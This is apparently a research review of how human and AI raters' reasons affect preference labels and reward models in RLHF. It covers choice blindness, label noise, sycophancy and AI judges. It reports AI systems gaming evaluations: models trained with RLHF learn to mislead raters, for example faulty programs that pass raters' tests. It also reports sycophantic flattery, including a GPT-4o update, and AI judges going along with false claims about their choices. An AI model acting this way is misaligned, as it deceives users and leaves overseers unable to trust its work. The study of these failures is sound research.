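DxHF falls somewhere between quoting the answers and arguing for one of them. Its claims come from the answers and it gives no verdict, but a model decides which claims to print in pale grey. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this could introduce bias and keep the original text available for that reason, but a rater in a hurry may not look at it. A project could measure the shading's influence by shading claims at random on some pairs and checking whether raters' choices follow it.

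Raters who write their own lists also overlook things, but they don't all overlook the same ones. Suppose a single point decides which response in each pair is better, and a rater who misses it picks the wrong one. Raters writing their own lists notice the point 60% of the time, while a model's list includes it for 75% of pairs. For a single label, the supplied list is clearly better, and matching it would take a majority vote of 11 independent raters writing their own lists.

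But what a reward model learns depends on which points the supplied list leaves out. If the missing 25% are all safety warnings, answers with warnings lose every comparison, and the reward model learns to penalise warnings. When raters write their own lists, those answers still win 60% of their comparisons, so the reward model learns the right preference from noisier labels.

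## Swapped answers: what reasons written after the choice reveal

Psychologists have doubted since the 1970s that people can report why they made a choice, which is what raters appear to do when they write down their reasons. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a sham consumer survey in which 52 passers-by said which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when the interviewer suggested it.

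Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by working out what would plausibly lead someone to make it, much as an outsider would, rather than by remembering how they made it. The reasons people give are therefore right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. A rater who chose the curt rice answer because it explained the toxin would probably say so, but one who chose the other answer because it came second would come up with a different reason.

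The stocking experiment doesn't show how often everyday reasons are wrong, because Nisbett and Wilson picked situations where they expected people to make mistakes. In a newer study, *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people choose between options with several attributes and then report how they had decided. Compared with what their choices revealed, the reports were often highly accurate, though some people did much better than others. The reports were also more accurate than the guesses of informed observers, which is hard to explain if people only infer their own reasons the way an observer would.

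Secretly swapping what someone chose is a more direct test. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photo they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at once in only 13% of 354 swaps, and in at most 26% when the researchers included people who said later that they had noticed. Their reasons for choosing the swapped faces were as confident and detailed as their other reasons. The researchers named this effect choice blindness.

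### Fifty raters and 200 swapped answers

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the same swap with preference labels. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. After half of the comparisons, participants saw a new page with one answer, under a heading that identified it as the one they had selected as better, and were asked to justify the choice. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected answer instead. The answer had no A or B label, and the other answer was no longer visible.

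One prompt asked why Lucifer is called the "morning star". A participant chose the answer that said Venus shines like a star in the morning sky and that people came to associate it with the Devil. The page then showed the other answer, which calls Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised this answer for "specific and accurate information" and cited the line about brightness, which wasn't in the answer they had chosen.

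Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps. Wu used AI models to sort all the justifications by which answer they described, then checked the results by hand:

| What the justification did | Swaps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objected to the swap | 18 (9%) | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Described the answer originally chosen | 69 (34.5%) | Praised details about Columbus's plans that only the chosen answer gave |
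| Described the swapped answer | 42 (21%) | Praised a list of steps that only the swapped answer had |
| Was too vague to match either answer | 71 (35.5%) | "Good response. I like it" |

The reasons were better than they seem from the fact that 91% of swaps went undetected. Participants clearly defended the wrong answer in only 21% of cases. Among the undetected swaps, 111 justifications were specific enough to trace to an answer, and 62% of those described the one the person had originally chosen. Those people may have written from memory without reading the page closely, or they may have noticed the swap and said nothing.

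There is good evidence that people often notice a swap without reporting it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, ran two swapping experiments with photographs and 64 people, then asked them to pick out the swapped pairs. Participants correctly picked out 135 of the 206 swaps they hadn't reported at the time. Their pupils had also widened at unreported swaps, a sign of surprise. Many said they thought they had pressed the wrong key or that the swaps were part of the experiment. But the result depended heavily on the pictures. People later identified 83% of unreported swaps with colour photographs but only 29% with black-and-white faces, and over a third of their picks with the faces were wrong.

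Some of Wu's participants also noticed the swapping but didn't mention it at the time. Thirty-nine of the 50 never objected to a swap, but nine of those 39 described the swapping in a questionnaire at the end. Wu argues that noticing a swap without reporting it makes no difference to training, because platforms record only labels. But this experiment recorded each participant's real choice before the swap, so the 91% is not an error rate for labels. A normal platform also wouldn't swap the answers.

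The set-up also made swaps easy to miss, whereas professional platforms often keep both answers on screen while raters explain their choices. Participants matched the original HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, so many of their choices may have been close to random, and someone who barely preferred one answer has little reason to object when shown the other.

### What a developer can learn from reasons after

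A reason can support a label without having caused it. When Stiennon and colleagues read their raters' explanations for some surprising choices, they could confirm that a summary had left out a key point. That is useful evidence that the label is defensible, but much weaker evidence of what drove the choice, because a rater who liked an answer for its length could honestly report a true and relevant point about its content. A developer who wants to know whether raters favour long answers should compare how often long answers win, rather than search the explanations for raters who say they prefer them.

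Better questions can help people describe more accurately how they chose. In Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, 30 people took part in a version of the face experiment. After some choices, an interviewer kept the photo face down and helped the participant relive the decision by asking what they had looked at first and what happened next, without ever asking why. People then noticed 80% of swaps, either immediately or when asked later, compared with 33% after the usual question. However, the interviewer knew which photos were swapped, and each interview took 17 to 45 minutes, which is far too long for routine labelling.

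Listing considerations first might also help raters notice swaps, because they would have written about both answers before choosing. Wu didn't test this. Even if it did help, noticing more swaps would show that raters remembered their choices better, not that they chose better.

### Fifteen AI judges

Wu also tested 15 AI models that could replace human raters. Each model compared 200 pairs of answers, chose one from each pair and explained why. The next message calmly and falsely told the model that it had preferred the other answer, and asked what made that one stronger. In one pilot case, DeepSeek-V3 had rejected an answer as "unhelpful and repetitive". When told that it had chosen this answer, it called the same text focused and clear.

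Most of the models corrected the mistake. Nine accepted the false attribution at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time. In another version of the test, the model's first reply contained only its choice, with no reasons. DeepSeek-R1 then accepted 51.7% of false attributions, up from 1.5%. Wu infers that some models detect the false attribution by comparing it with their earlier written reasoning.

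DeepSeek-R1 was an extreme case. Removing the reasons significantly raised acceptance in four of the 15 models and lowered it in one, and six models rejected nearly every false attribution with or without the reasons. The comparison with human choice blindness is also loose, because the model could still read its original choice in the conversation. A model that agrees it chose B when the conversation shows it chose A may just be going along with the user.

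Wu tested that tendency separately by correctly stating the model's choice, then telling it that the other answer was much better and that it should reconsider. Among the 13 models with usable results, the median model dropped its choice 91.4% of the time. So a model may drop a choice even when it remembers making it. All 15 models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

Models tend to stick with an answer shown to them as their own. But Kumaran and colleagues (2025) found in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* that when they attributed the earlier answer to a different model, showing it made no significant difference to how often the model being tested changed its mind (33.2%, against 31.3% with the answer hidden). A project that asks an AI judge to justify "your choice" therefore gives that choice an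 advantage over one presented as someone else's.

### How many wrong labels a reward model can absorb

To test how unreliable labels affect reward models, Wu randomly flipped some of the 160,800 training labels in HH-RLHF and trained two models on the result, DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (two billion). The reward margin is how much higher, on average, a model scores the preferred answer than the rejected one. It halved when about 16.3% of labels were flipped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma.

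Pairwise accuracy, the usual check, hardly moved at first. It is the share of test pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred answer higher. The figures for DeBERTa were:

| Labels flipped | Fall in accuracy | Test pairs where the model's preference changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11.3% |
| 20% | 2.5 points | n/a |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20.4% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 43.7% |

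Accuracy hides the damage partly because it ignores the size of the gap. Suppose raters prefer A to B 90% of the time, which in the Bradley-Terry model with $\beta$ at 1 means a gap of 2.20. If a fifth of the labels are flipped, A wins only 74% of the time:

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74, \qquad \ln\frac{0.74}{0.26} \approx 1.05$$

The gap has more than halved, but A still scores higher, so the pair still counts as correct. Random flips can't reverse the order until they reach 50%, at least with unlimited data.

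Changes in opposite directions also cancel out in the accuracy figure. With 10% of labels flipped, the model changed its preference on 11.3% of test pairs, but accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6.1% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. The pairs that became "right" aren't necessarily improvements, since the test labels contain mistakes too.

A smaller margin can be harmless. If every gap shrinks by half, the model still ranks all answers in the same order, and a developer can scale the rewards back up. Changed preferences are more serious. Wu tested their effect by having each reward model pick the best of up to 64 answers to a prompt, then scoring the picks with a model trained on the unflipped labels. The benefit of picking shrank as more labels were flipped and disappeared at 50%. The damaged models' own scores for their picks still rose with the number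 of answers, because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first eight. A developer who watched only those scores would see steady improvement even when the picks were no better.

Which labels are wrong matters as well as how many. When Wu flipped the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, DeBERTa's preference changed on 40% of test pairs, nearly as many as when half of all labels were flipped at random. Flipping the 30% with the largest margins changed only 23%. Wu's explanation is that reward models learn disproportionately from close calls. Training pushes the rewards in proportion to the probability the model still gives to the answer that lost. At a gap of 2 in favour of the recorded winner, that probability is 12%, and at a gap of 0 it is 50%, so close pairs go on shaping the model after it has learned the clear ones. (A flipped clear pair gives a push of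 88% in the wrong direction, so this can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps the correctly labelled pairs teach the obvious distinctions well enough to outweigh it.)

Careless raters wouldn't do this much harm, because someone who clicks at random on close pairs still gets half of them right. Reversing every close pair is more like the effect of a strong shared bias, such as all raters settling close calls by picking the answer with a particular fault.

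Based on these results, if listing considerations first reduced the share of flipped labels from 20% to 10%, DeBERTa's accuracy would rise by only 1.6 points, which a small trial could easily miss. A trial should also measure the quality of the answers each reward model picks, using a judge that played no part in the training.

### Making up one's mind before writing the list

A rater who lists reasons before choosing may already have settled on an answer. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment that shows how the list could then go wrong. Students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent and behaved either warmly or coldly. Most who saw the warm version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The second group said that these features had made them dislike him, when in fact their dislike of him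 had made the features irritating. Similarly, a rater who warms to the friendly rice answer could list "clear" for it and "abrupt" against the other, and sincerely believe that these points decided the choice.

This kind of slant can start within a few sentences. *Predecisional Information Distortion* (DeKay, 2015) reviews experiments in which people learned about two options one fact at a time. Once they leaned towards one option, they judged later facts in its favour, even when a fact was the same for both, such as two apartments with equally "tasteful, newly renovated interiors". Putting facts that favour one option first typically shifted the share of people choosing it by 20 to 30 percentage points, although everyone saw the same facts in the end. Paying people for accuracy didn't remove the distortion.

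Delaying the click wouldn't necessarily help, either. Russo, Meloy and Medvec (1998), in *Predecisional distortion of product information*, found the distortion even when people didn't have to choose, and the distortion before a choice was roughly twice as large as the better-known distortion after one. Filling in every box also doesn't guarantee a fair list. In *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation*, people looked for a balance of positive and negative information before choosing, but still evaluated it in favour of the option they preferred. A rater could fill all four boxes equally and still treat the missing toxin warning as a small omission and the curt tone as a serious fault.

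In one study that DeKay describes, the distortion disappeared when people considered detailed descriptions of the attributes before they began choosing. This suggests having raters read the prompt, then write down what a good answer needs before they see either answer. Someone who has written "must say whether it's safe, and why" will find it harder to overlook that a friendly answer gives no good reason. Wu also recommends procedures that "require explicit decision criteria before commitment", but didn't test any.

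Criteria written this early can't include anything the rater learns from the answers. Someone who has never heard of the toxin won't ask for a warning about it. A project could combine the two steps by having raters write criteria first, then read one answer and list its good and bad points before opening the second. A preference for the second answer couldn't slant their notes on the first, because they wouldn't have read it yet, but liking the first answer's tone still could. The project would also need to vary which answer comes first, because raters who already favour the first answer might slant their notes on the second.

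## Sycophantic answers: whether a list would stop raters rewarding them

Many raters may share a bias toward answers that agree with the user, even when the user is wrong. If they do, the reward model learns to score sycophantic answers highly.

### How much labels reward agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether raters favored sycophantic answers in 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was friendlier or more truthful, and a statistical model predicted the raters' choices from those features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of being preferred, though an authoritative tone was sometimes a better one. Raters also tended to prefer more truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by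 more than about six percentage points.

The researchers also wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. They paired answers that corrected the user with persuasive answers that agreed, each picked from 4,096 drafts. The reward model for Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant, scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually gave a higher score to a correction that explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. Human raters also tended to prefer explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

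Later work suggests that the lean is real but uneven. Agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to judge both the user's claim and how far each answer agreed with it. They compared HH-RLHF with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own prompts, and Community Alignment, which has raters in five countries. The table shows how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

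| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two answers most often agreed with the user equally. Much of the lean toward the more agreeable answer comes from cases where the user was right, which weakens the claim that raters simply like flattery. The 23.4-point lean in Chatbot Arena is still a problem for anyone who trains on those votes, because rewarding even justified agreement could teach a model to agree with users in general.

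Raters may be rewarding warmth more than false agreement. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice. The preferred answers had more emotional validation and more indirect language, but they weren't significantly more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

Preference labels probably aren't the only cause of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped an answer when the user objected, while every version with further training sometimes did. That further training includes imitating example answers as well as learning from preferences. Sharma and colleagues also found sycophancy in Claude 2 before its reinforcement learning began.

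### How training enlarges a small lean

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically why a small lean can matter. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time when the user is wrong. In the Bradley-Terry model with $\beta$ at 1, this gives agreeing answers a reward advantage $g$ of $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.20. Suppose also that a model agrees with a share $p$ of users' mistakes before RLHF, and that all agreeing answers have one reward and all correcting answers another. Ideal training of strength $s$ changes the share to

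$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{sg}}{p\,e^{sg} + 1 - p}$$

If $p$ is 20% and $s$ is 10, the model ends up agreeing with 65% of mistakes. If a list lowered the raters' preference for the agreeing answer from 55% to 45%, $g$ would be −0.20 and the model would end up agreeing with only 3%. The strength of 10 is invented and real training is messier, but if the labels were close to evenly split, a list wouldn't need to change many of them to make the model agree with fewer mistakes.

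Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on prompts containing a false belief. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, answers that agreed with the belief got a higher average reward than answers that corrected it. Using the reward to pick the best of several answers increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts.

RLHF can also make wrong answers more convincing when the user hasn't stated any belief. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people judged models' answers before and after training. They had three minutes to check an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to check a program, which they could run. Correctness barely improved, but approval rose in all three tests:

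| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passage, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Program, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), more than most people can read in three minutes. Raters could look for a particular fact but couldn't check everything. One rater approved a wrong answer that contained made-up evidence, commenting that "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". On a list, that comment would look like a solid point in the answer's favour.

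Raters of programs typically wrote two or three simple tests, and Wen and colleagues designed the reward to match. After training, the model wrote faulty programs that could pass every test a rater tried. A model could similarly learn to satisfy the considerations raters usually list. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the answers improved and misled people far less often, so more accurate labels would be worth some effort.

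The best-known case of sycophancy in a released product involved feedback from users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because a small group of users had seemed to like it in tests.

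A list wouldn't have fixed the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, because few users would fill in four boxes to rate a chat. The testers' unease, which turned out to be justified, also weakens the case for lists, because a rater with the same vague feeling would have had little to write down.

### A missing brother and a 24-hour wait

One of the misconceptions that Sharma and colleagues used is that you should wait 24 hours before reporting someone missing. Suppose a user writes that their brother didn't come home last night, that the police won't take a report for 24 hours, and that they want to know what to do until then. Answer A sympathises, suggests calling his friends and the local hospitals, and lists what to take to the police tomorrow. Answer B tells the user not to wait and to call the police now. Two raters might fill in the boxes like this:

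| Box | Rater who exposes the error | Rater who misses it |
|---|---|---|
| For A | Kind, useful checklist | Supportive, clear steps |
| Against A | Tells the user to wait a day. Is that a real rule? | A bit long |
| For B | Gets the police involved now | Short |
| Against B | No sympathy | Blunt, contradicts the user |

The first rater has turned the user's assumption into a claim that someone can look up. The second rater's points all describe the answers fairly, so a supervisor checking the list for careless work would find nothing wrong. But the list makes A look better because of the qualities that make its mistake easy to accept.

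People seem to notice these qualities. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They were more likely than people who chose another AI to say that theirs understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. If asked to list its good points, they would probably have written "understands me", which is sincere but isn't evidence of accuracy.

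Treating "supportive" as a merit can also change what a model learns. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI model write a scoring guide for supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The guide rewarded answers that "validate their views" and penalised those that "challenge the user's position". A small model trained with this guide agreed inappropriately 6.0 percentage points more often than one trained with a guide that favoured the opposite quality. The average difference was 3.0 points across 20 such values, which the researchers had picked because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. Among 20 randomly chosen values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. OpenAI makes a similar point in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, writing that qualities such as supportiveness in ChatGPT's default personality can have unintended side effects.

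### When the rater can check, can't check or shares the mistake

A list is most likely to help when the rater can check the fact. A rater can search for "Tells the user to wait a day" in a few seconds, but still needs the time, a search tool and some reason for doubt. Because the false claim comes from the user, a rater looking for faults in the answers may never question it. Asking raters "Does the user assume anything that might be false?" would direct their attention to it better than four general boxes.

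Raters who can't check the answers can only compare how convincing they are, even if they list considerations first. Sharma and colleagues' human raters had no internet access, so they couldn't check answers unless they already knew the subject. Listing might help a correction that explains itself, since "explains why" is an easy point to write, but hurt a bare correction, which gives the rater little to put in the "for" box. The most useful entry would be "I can't tell whether this is true", and the form should let a rater who writes that decline to choose. Giving raters evidence could help, but giving people arguments can mislead them even on easy questions.

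A rater who shares the false belief will write "wrong, you have to wait 24 hours" against the correct answer. The list then gives the rater one more reason to choose A. It mainly helps a reviewer who knows the rule see why the label is wrong.

Shapira and colleagues similarly distinguish raters who favour a supportive answer because they share the user's belief from raters who favour it without sharing that belief. They conjecture that labels are more sycophantic when people rate answers to their own prompts, but they didn't test this. The high figure for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena fits the conjecture. However, HH-RLHF, whose raters chose as if they had written the requests, has a much lower figure for those claims and a slightly higher one overall. The datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions, so this comparison can't show whether the conjecture is true.

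It's also hard to tell these conditions apart in Sharma and colleagues' results. They graded each misconception's difficulty by the probability Claude 2 gave it of being true. On the hardest ones, the reward model may have favoured sycophantic answers because it also treated the misconception as true, rather than because the answers agreed with the user.

A single accuracy figure could hide opposite effects. Here is an invented example with 100 pairs:

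| Rater's position | Pairs | Right without a list | Right with a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can check | 50 | 70% | 90% |
| Can't check | 30 | 50% | 45% |
| Shares the false belief | 20 | 30% | 20% |
| All pairs | 100 | 56% | 62.5% |

The list raises overall accuracy by 6.5 points. But on the 50 pairs where raters share the mistake or can't check it, accuracy falls from 42% to 35%. The reward model would get better at rejecting obvious errors but worse at rejecting those people have trouble recognising.

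### What a direct test would need

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned raters to write reasons, rate accuracy or check facts before choosing between a sycophantic and an accurate answer. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) note in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that research on sycophancy doesn't evaluate how people perceive the answers, which may partly explain the lack of such experiments.

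Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They took 100 opinionated questions, such as whether modern art is just lazy, and rewrote the answers so that one version agreed with the user excessively. Three raters judged each pair and then justified their choice. The raters preferred the sycophantic version about half the time, while AI evaluators preferred it roughly 75% to 85% of the time. The instructions warned raters that submissions with careless justifications would be rejected, so they may have read more carefully than usual. The study had no comparison group that judged the pairs without giving reasons, and the questions were mostly about opinions rather than facts.

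A project could test this directly by changing only the user's message. Some raters would see a user ask whether there is a waiting period, others would see a user assume that there is one, and both groups would compare the same two answers. If the second group chose the "wait" answer more often, the user's belief would be the cause. Giving half of each group a list would show whether it weakens that effect. The project would also need to record whether raters could look up the rule and what they believed beforehand.

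### Discounting suspect labels afterwards

Horter and colleagues leave the rater's form alone and adjust the labels after collection. An AI judge estimates the probability $D$ that a cognitive bias influenced the rater's choice. The label then gets its own rationality parameter:

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the estimated chance of bias at which $\beta$ falls to one half, and $k$ sets how sharply it falls. If $\theta$ is 0.5 and $k$ is 10, a label with a 20% chance of bias gets a $\beta$ of 0.95, and one with a 90% chance gets 0.02. When training starts and both answers have equal rewards, the first label has about 50 times as much effect on the reward model as the second. The estimate depends on which answer the rater chose, so labels from a rater who avoids the bias keep nearly full weight.

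In the simulation where standard training had cut sound answers to 1.8%, the adjusted model gave them 67.6% of the time, and 53.5% when there were five biased labels for every sound one instead of three. But sycophancy wasn't one of the biases tested. The gains also depended on how often the judge recognised a bias. They were over 80 points for each of the 21 biases it recognised more than 85% of the time, but at most one point for the four it recognised less than 55% of the time.

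It is unclear whether an AI judge would recognise sycophancy. The evaluators in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* favoured sycophantic answers, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave their grader instructions and examples for detecting it, and the grader matched expert judgments on 92.9% of 99 test cases. A judge would also have to tell sycophantic agreement from justified agreement, or it would discount raters for correctly preferring an answer that agrees with a user who is right.

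Discounting takes none of the raters' time and works on labels that a project already has. Unlike a list, it can't turn a wrong label into a right one. If every rater believes in the 24-hour wait, all the labels favour answer A, and discounting them still leaves no labels that favour B. A list wouldn't help those raters, so the project would need either people who know the rule or a reliable source that states it.

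## AI raters that write their reasons first

Many developers now use AI models as raters. The effect of writing reasons is easier to isolate with these models because the same model can label the same pairs with reasons before its choice, after it, or not at all, without remembering its earlier labels. A model also can't opt out of the longer form, as careless workers may have done when Kutlu and colleagues asked for quotations.

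A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends only on the text so far, so its written reasons can affect its choice only if it writes them first. Putting the reasons box first guarantees much less with human raters, who may have picked an answer before typing anything.

### Before, after or not at all

In an early test, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, had Google's PaLM 2 choose between texts that people had already compared. In one version the model simply chose. In the other it first explained which text was better, and the researchers added the explanation to the prompt before asking for the choice. They ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results. The table shows how often the model's choice matched the human label:

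| Instructions | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, no reasons | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Short, reasons first | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Detailed, no reasons | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, reasons first | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |

With short instructions, writing reasons first raised agreement by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. With detailed instructions it added at most 0.6 points, and for summaries, detailed instructions without reasons did about as well as short instructions with them. Each task had 3,000 to 4,000 pairs, so 1.4 points is a net gain of about 50 pairs. Generating several explanations and averaging the resulting choices lowered agreement, even though averaging normally reduces noise.

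Asking an AI judge to write its reasons first can also change its scores without improving them. In *LLM as a Scorer* (2024), a version of GPT-4 gave flawed dialogues an average score of 5.34 when it wrote its reasons first and 3.26 when it scored first. If writing reasons first raises two answers' scores equally, the preference between them stays the same, but more answers will reach a fixed pass mark.

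A more recent paper, *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested all three versions and measured their effects on the trained model. Judges decided whether answers to medical and scientific questions met each item on a list of criteria. The researchers trained small language models on these verdicts, and a stronger model graded the results. Two judges, two models in training and four tests gave 16 comparisons. Training worked best or tied for best in 12 of them when the judge wrote its critique after the verdict, compared with three when it wrote the critique first and three when it gave only a verdict.

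Counting wins exaggerates the difference. With the weaker judge, the trained models scored an average of 0.018 higher when the critique came after the verdict instead of before it, on a scale where a perfect answer scores 1. With the stronger judge, the average gain was 0.0005. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an inaccurate critique can mislead a weak judge. But dropping the critique should prevent that just as well, and with the weaker judge this raised scores by only 0.008 compared with writing the critique first. The other 0.010 must come from the wording of the prompts or from chance. Perhaps telling a model that it will have to explain its verdict changes the verdict, as it might with a person.

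The researchers also had another model check whether each critique supported its verdict. In seven of eight settings, critiques written after the verdict supported it more often than those written before. Rationalization would produce the same result, since a judge that has already chosen a verdict only has to write a critique that fits it. So a close match between reasons and label isn't evidence that the reasons came first.

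Many current models reason at length before their visible reply, which makes it harder to test whether writing reasons first improves their labels. Asking such a model to state its verdict first may change only the order of the visible reply.

### Where thinking first helps

Some models have a switch for this hidden reasoning. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, used it to compare small Qwen 3 models with thinking on and off. These are the results for the largest, with four billion parameters, on pairs from RewardBench:

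| Type of pair | Plain | Three plain judgments combined | Supplied rubric | Thinking first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 95.1% | 96.1% | 93.2% | 96.1% |
| Hard chat | 60.1% | 61.7% | 68.9% | 78.8% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 84.5% | 95.3% | 87.7% |
| Reasoning | 77.1% | 77.8% | 78.5% | 96.1% |

Thinking took 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation as one plain judgment, so it used less computation than three plain judgments and did far better on the difficult pairs. Three independent raters who were each right 60.1% of the time would reach 65% by majority vote. The model's majority vote reached only 61.7%, presumably because it repeated the same mistakes.

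Thinking also made the judge less swayed by length. When the researchers had another model pad the rejected answers, the judge's average consistency was 83.5% with thinking and 73.9% without.

Safety was the exception, where judges did best with a supplied rubric. The rubric described what a proper refusal looks like, and a judge can't work out a developer's policy just by thinking. The researchers wrote separate rubrics for each part of the benchmark, so these may have fitted the test unusually well. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored below 50% on hard chat and safety even with thinking on.

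A case analysis in *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) found a similar split. Reasoning helped judges check steps in maths and code but made little difference for factual recall. In some cases it made their judgments worse by bringing in irrelevant considerations, which is close to what Wilson and Schooler thought happened to their students.

More reasoning doesn't always improve AI raters' judgments. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) found that lowering the judges' reasoning effort changed neither their accuracy nor their leniency. However, the judges were already right 96.5% of the time on average in the accuracy task, so their accuracy had little room to improve.

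### When reasons remove useful doubt

A judge that scores an answer from 1 to 9 assigns a probability to every score, and a developer can average the scores, weighted by these probabilities, instead of using only the most likely one. Suppose a judge gives answers A and B each a 60% chance of a 7, but gives A a 40% chance of an 8 and B a 40% chance of a 6. The most likely score is 7 for both, but the averages are 7.4 and 6.6, so the judge prefers A. If writing reasons first makes the judge certain of a 7 for both, the averages tie as well.

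Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* that written reasoning narrows the spread of scores. When they used the average score, judges were more accurate without written reasons in 30 of 40 comparisons. Llama-3.1-8B, scoring answers one at a time on RewardBench, was right 72.7% of the time with reasons and 79.3% without.

The result was different when judges had to name the better of two answers, the task closest to a preference label. Reasons usually helped the smaller models. With reasons, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 90.5% to 88.6% on RewardBench but rose from 85.9% to 87.3% on a second test.

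The model's internal activity may still carry information about its uncertainty. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) trained a simple statistical probe on the internal activity of judges that reason first. The probe's confidence estimates matched the judges' actual accuracy better than the judges' stated confidence did.

### Writing the criteria first

Some judges write down what a good answer needs before they score. One is DeepSeek-GRM, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*. It reads the prompt and the answers, writes principles suited to that question, critiques each answer against them and then scores each from 1 to 10. For the rice question, a principle might be "must say whether the rice is safe, and why".

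DeepSeek-GRM averaged 69.9 on four benchmarks, compared with 67.5 for a version that wrote no principles. A conventional reward model, which outputs a number directly, scored 68.6 with the same base model and all the compatible training data. Summing the scores from 32 runs raised DeepSeek-GRM's average to 71.0, and using a second model to discard poor critiques raised it to 72.8.

The results differ greatly between benchmarks, which the average doesn't show. On the benchmark of questions with checkable answers, the conventional model scored 66.7 and DeepSeek-GRM scored 59.8. This is surprising if writing reasons is meant to help with checking. One possible explanation is that a model can state a principle such as "the answer must be correct" without working through the problem.

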